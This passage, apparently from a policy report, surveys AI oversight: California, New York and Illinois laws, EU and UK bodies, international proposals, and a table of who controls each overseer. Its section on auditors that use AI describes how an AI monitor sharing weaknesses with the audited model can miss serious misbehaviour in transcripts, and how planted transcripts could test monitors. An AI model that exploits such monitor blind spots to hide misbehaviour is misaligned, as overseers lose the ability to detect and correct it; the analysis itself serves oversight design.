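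### State laws

Some American states have made parts of this oversight compulsory. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places its strictest duties on companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and report on their assessment of each new model, including how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

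A developer that discovers a critical safety incident has 15 days to report it to the same office, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish a framework and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers.

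Once both laws are in force, two state governments may receive a report of the same incident. This offers some protection if one of them ignores it. However, both will start from the company's account, so a convincing but false explanation could mislead both. Neither will learn of an incident that the company fails to recognise, as happened at OpenAI for two months in 2026. Neither state has authority to review how the other handled a report, although officials could share what they know.

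Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors may find problems that a developer has not noticed or does not want to report. How many they find will depend on who chooses and pays them, what access they get, and whether anyone repeats a sample of their work. If California and New York also relied on the Illinois audits, the states would save money, but all three could repeat one auditor's mistake.

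The three states are useful to one another partly because no president can dismiss their governors or attorneys general. But Congress could override all three states' laws with one statute. In December 2025 Trump also ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union mostly divides AI oversight by type of product. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises the companies that provide general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most of the systems that other companies build with those models, such as software for choosing job applicants. If a national authority cannot complete an investigation because a company will not share information about the underlying model, the authority can ask the AI Office to obtain that information.

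The providers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A national authority might therefore notice that the AI Office had done nothing about a dangerous model, but it could not take over the investigation. A panel of independent scientists can also formally alert the AI Office to a suspected risk. The AI Office may then use its powers against the company, but it does not have to.

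National authorities can object to each other's orders against AI systems, but this process cannot correct a wrong decision that a system is safe. If Spain's authority orders an AI system off the market as dangerous, another country's authority can object within three months, and the Commission then decides whether the order was justified. If Spain's authority instead wrongly decides that the system is safe, there is no order to object to. Another authority could investigate the system in its own country, but it would have to suspect a problem first.

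The Commission both supervises the models and settles these disputes, so a mistake by the Commission, or political pressure on it, could affect both levels. EU courts can review its fines. The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote but cannot dismiss only the people responsible for AI.

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It said the institute would concentrate on serious threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and other crimes, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The government could change the mandate by announcement because the institute was part of a ministry and had no statute of its own.

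This is a form of democratic control, since British ministers answer to Parliament. But a future minister could just as easily tell the institute to stop studying a danger that embarrassed the government. The institute has also depended on companies' voluntary cooperation for access to unreleased models, so a company could prevent an inquiry by refusing access.

The British and American AI safety institutes tested some models together in late 2024. Joint testing saves scarce experts' time and lets each institute learn the other's methods, but matching results would be more informative if the institutes tested separately.

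### The call for international oversight

In November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. One advantage of an international overseer would be that no single president or parliament could dismiss its leaders. It could also compare laboratories in different countries, as the IAEA compares nuclear plants.

A secretary-general cannot make governments accept inspections, and Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. The countries with the most advanced AI companies have the most to lose from letting foreigners see their models, and without those countries an inspectorate would miss most of the danger. Even if they agreed, public accountability would be a problem, because a citizen who thought the inspectors were incompetent would have to persuade a national government, which would then have to persuade the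 others.

### Auditors that use AI

Overseers will probably need AI to examine AI, because a model can produce far more text than people can read. Transluce expects to review many transcripts at OpenAI and can use some of its own software. Companies give METR access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

This can create the shared weakness that Ghanem and Al-Bander describe if the auditor's tool is built on the same model as the audited system. Suppose an AI tool searches 100,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain serious misbehaviour. It flags 80 but misses the other 20, because whatever caused the model to misbehave in that way also prevents the tool from recognising it as misbehaviour.

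People could read a random sample of the transcripts that the tool did not flag, but reading 1,000 would give them only about an 18% chance of finding any of the 20. A second tool based on another developer's model might find half of the 20. METR has received tokens from several competing developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so it could use one company's model to examine another's.

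Switching to another developer's model may not remove every shared weakness, because AI companies train their models on much of the same text and borrow each other's methods. An assessor could test for shared weaknesses by planting transcripts that contain known misbehaviour, then checking which tools find them. The assessor's report should name the models and tools it used, so that a second assessor can choose different ones.

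Another difficulty is that the software around a model can change what the model can do, according to remarks by Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, reported in EconoTimes. A weaker model with better software may outperform a stronger one. Two assessors may disagree because they tested different combinations of model and software. To repeat a test properly, the second assessor may need the first one's software and access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Companies guard their weights closely, so checking an assessment could require more trust than the original assessment did.

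### Who controls the overseers

In most of these arrangements, someone can read an overseer's report or question its decision, but none routinely has another independent body repeat a sample of the overseer's work.

| Arrangement | Who selects the overseer | Who pays | Who can remove it | Who publishes | Who re-checks its work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts tokens | Anthropic, by ending access | METR, after Anthropic's redactions | Nobody assigned |
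| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing costs | The pilot ends after six weeks; OpenAI decides on any further access | Transluce, after OpenAI's redactions | Nobody assigned; OpenAI's board committee reads the full findings |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Each company | Each company | Each company | No rule in the December commitments | A board committee reviews the company's compliance |
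| California's SB 53 | The governor appoints the head of the emergency office; voters elect the attorney general | The state | The governor or voters | Companies publish frameworks; the state publishes summaries | Courts, if the state seeks a penalty |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission | The EU budget | The Commission, which the European Parliament can dismiss as a whole | The Commission | EU courts, if a company challenges a decision |
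| UK AI Security Institute | The government | The government | The government | The institute | Nobody assigned; Parliament can question ministers |
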